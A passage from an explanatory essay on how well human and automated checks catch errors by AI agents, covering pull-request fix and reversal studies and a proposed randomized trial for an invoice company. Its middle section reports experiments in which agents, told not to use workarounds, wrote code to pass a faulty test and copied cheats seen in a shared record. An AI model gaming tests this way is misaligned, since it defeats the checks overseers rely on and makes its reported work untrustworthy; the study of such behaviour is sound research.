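In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent requests for 30 days and found a verified fix for 4.5% of them. Over a shared period in the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

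*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured a more drastic correction, the complete reversal of a change within 90 days. Among 26,283 merged requests, developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often as changes by people. Reversal rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Yet Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes among the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, so the ranking depends on whether a study counts reversals or follow-up fixes.

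Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared changes that had received more and less review. Across all projects, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. But within a project, with the number of files held constant, a change with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Review is unlikely to cause bugs. Difficult changes probably get more comments and contain more mistakes, which makes it hard to see any benefit from review.

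At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work declined slightly as human review coverage fell, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The lost reviews may have caught few problems, or automated reviews may have replaced them. People may also have started by dropping reviews of the safest changes. Many defects take longer than two weeks to appear, and those that nobody notices don't lead to fixes or reversals.

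Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that review helped when they tested a change against something outside the proposed code. One of them ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated run had passed. They said that only reading the change, or confirming what the automatic tests had already shown, added little. These are the views of two people, but they favour giving reviewers an external measurement over asking them to read more.

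### When a rejected output still spreads

The formula treats the agents' error rate as fixed, regardless of the check. That can be wrong when agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. Agents were instructed not to use any workaround, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

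Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, a second model reviewed each submission before it went into the record. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) also cheated, possibly because the record showed them working code that passed the test when every honest solution had failed.

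Rejecting a cheat therefore did little to prevent copying, but it still kept that cheat from being accepted. If the same reviewer had checked the 59 new cheats equally well, probably none would have got through. A reviewer who catches 60% of cheats would have let about 24 through. If a reviewer with that catch rate checked every output, but the visible rejections raised the error rate 2.5-fold, the check would have no net benefit, because the 40% of errors it missed would equal the original number of errors.

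In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. When the cheat was unlabelled, 20% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 82% when the record already listed it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem, so the cheating did not last in that setting.

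Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks also gave agents a reason to cheat, because no honest solution could pass. An accidental error, such as reading $1,200 as $1,600, may not spread the same way. But if the invoice agents can read past payments, one approved remark about freight could teach them to attribute other discrepancies to freight.

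Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Nobody has tested whether removing rejected work from the shared record stops the copying. Removing it would be an easy precaution for the invoice company, which can show an earlier rejection to the clerk who reviews the corrected payment without showing it to the other agents.

### The missing trials

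None of these studies randomly assigned live work to go through or skip a checkpoint. Sherlock's 18.3% gain in accuracy came from benchmark tasks, and Anthropic's 1,053 testers worked in an environment built for the study. Vaid controlled what the agents saw, but on artificial problems. The evidence from live work comes from people and companies that chose their own checks.

The invoice company could run the missing trial. About 0.6% of its payments are still wrong after the ledger match. It could send a random half of its payments to a clerk, pay the other half directly, and then audit both halves. If the clerk catches 60% of the errors, the error rate in the reviewed half falls to 0.24%. About 5,000 payments in each half would give the company an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, so one month of payments would be enough.

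About 18 more errors would get through in the unreviewed half, costing the company $7,200, but it would save $10,000 on reviews. The audit would cost extra. The company could also keep its largest payments out of the trial and review all of them.

A weak check is much harder to evaluate. If review caught only 13.6% of errors, it would lower the error rate from 0.6% to about 0.52%. Detecting that difference would take about 131,000 payments in each half of the trial, or more than two years of invoices. Planting known errors among the payments would reveal the low catch rate much sooner.

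Assigning individual payments at random would also miss some effects of scale. A clerk who reviews half the payments may be more alert than one who reviews them all, and agents working on one half may copy what they see in the other half. To measure these effects, a company would have to assign whole teams or whole weeks to each arrangement, which takes more time and more data.

Software projects could run a similar trial by randomly exempting some low-risk pull requests from human review and tracking later fixes for several months. Difficult changes would then be equally common in both groups, so a difference in defects would be due to the review. Comparing human approval with an automated check would require a third group, tracked the same way.
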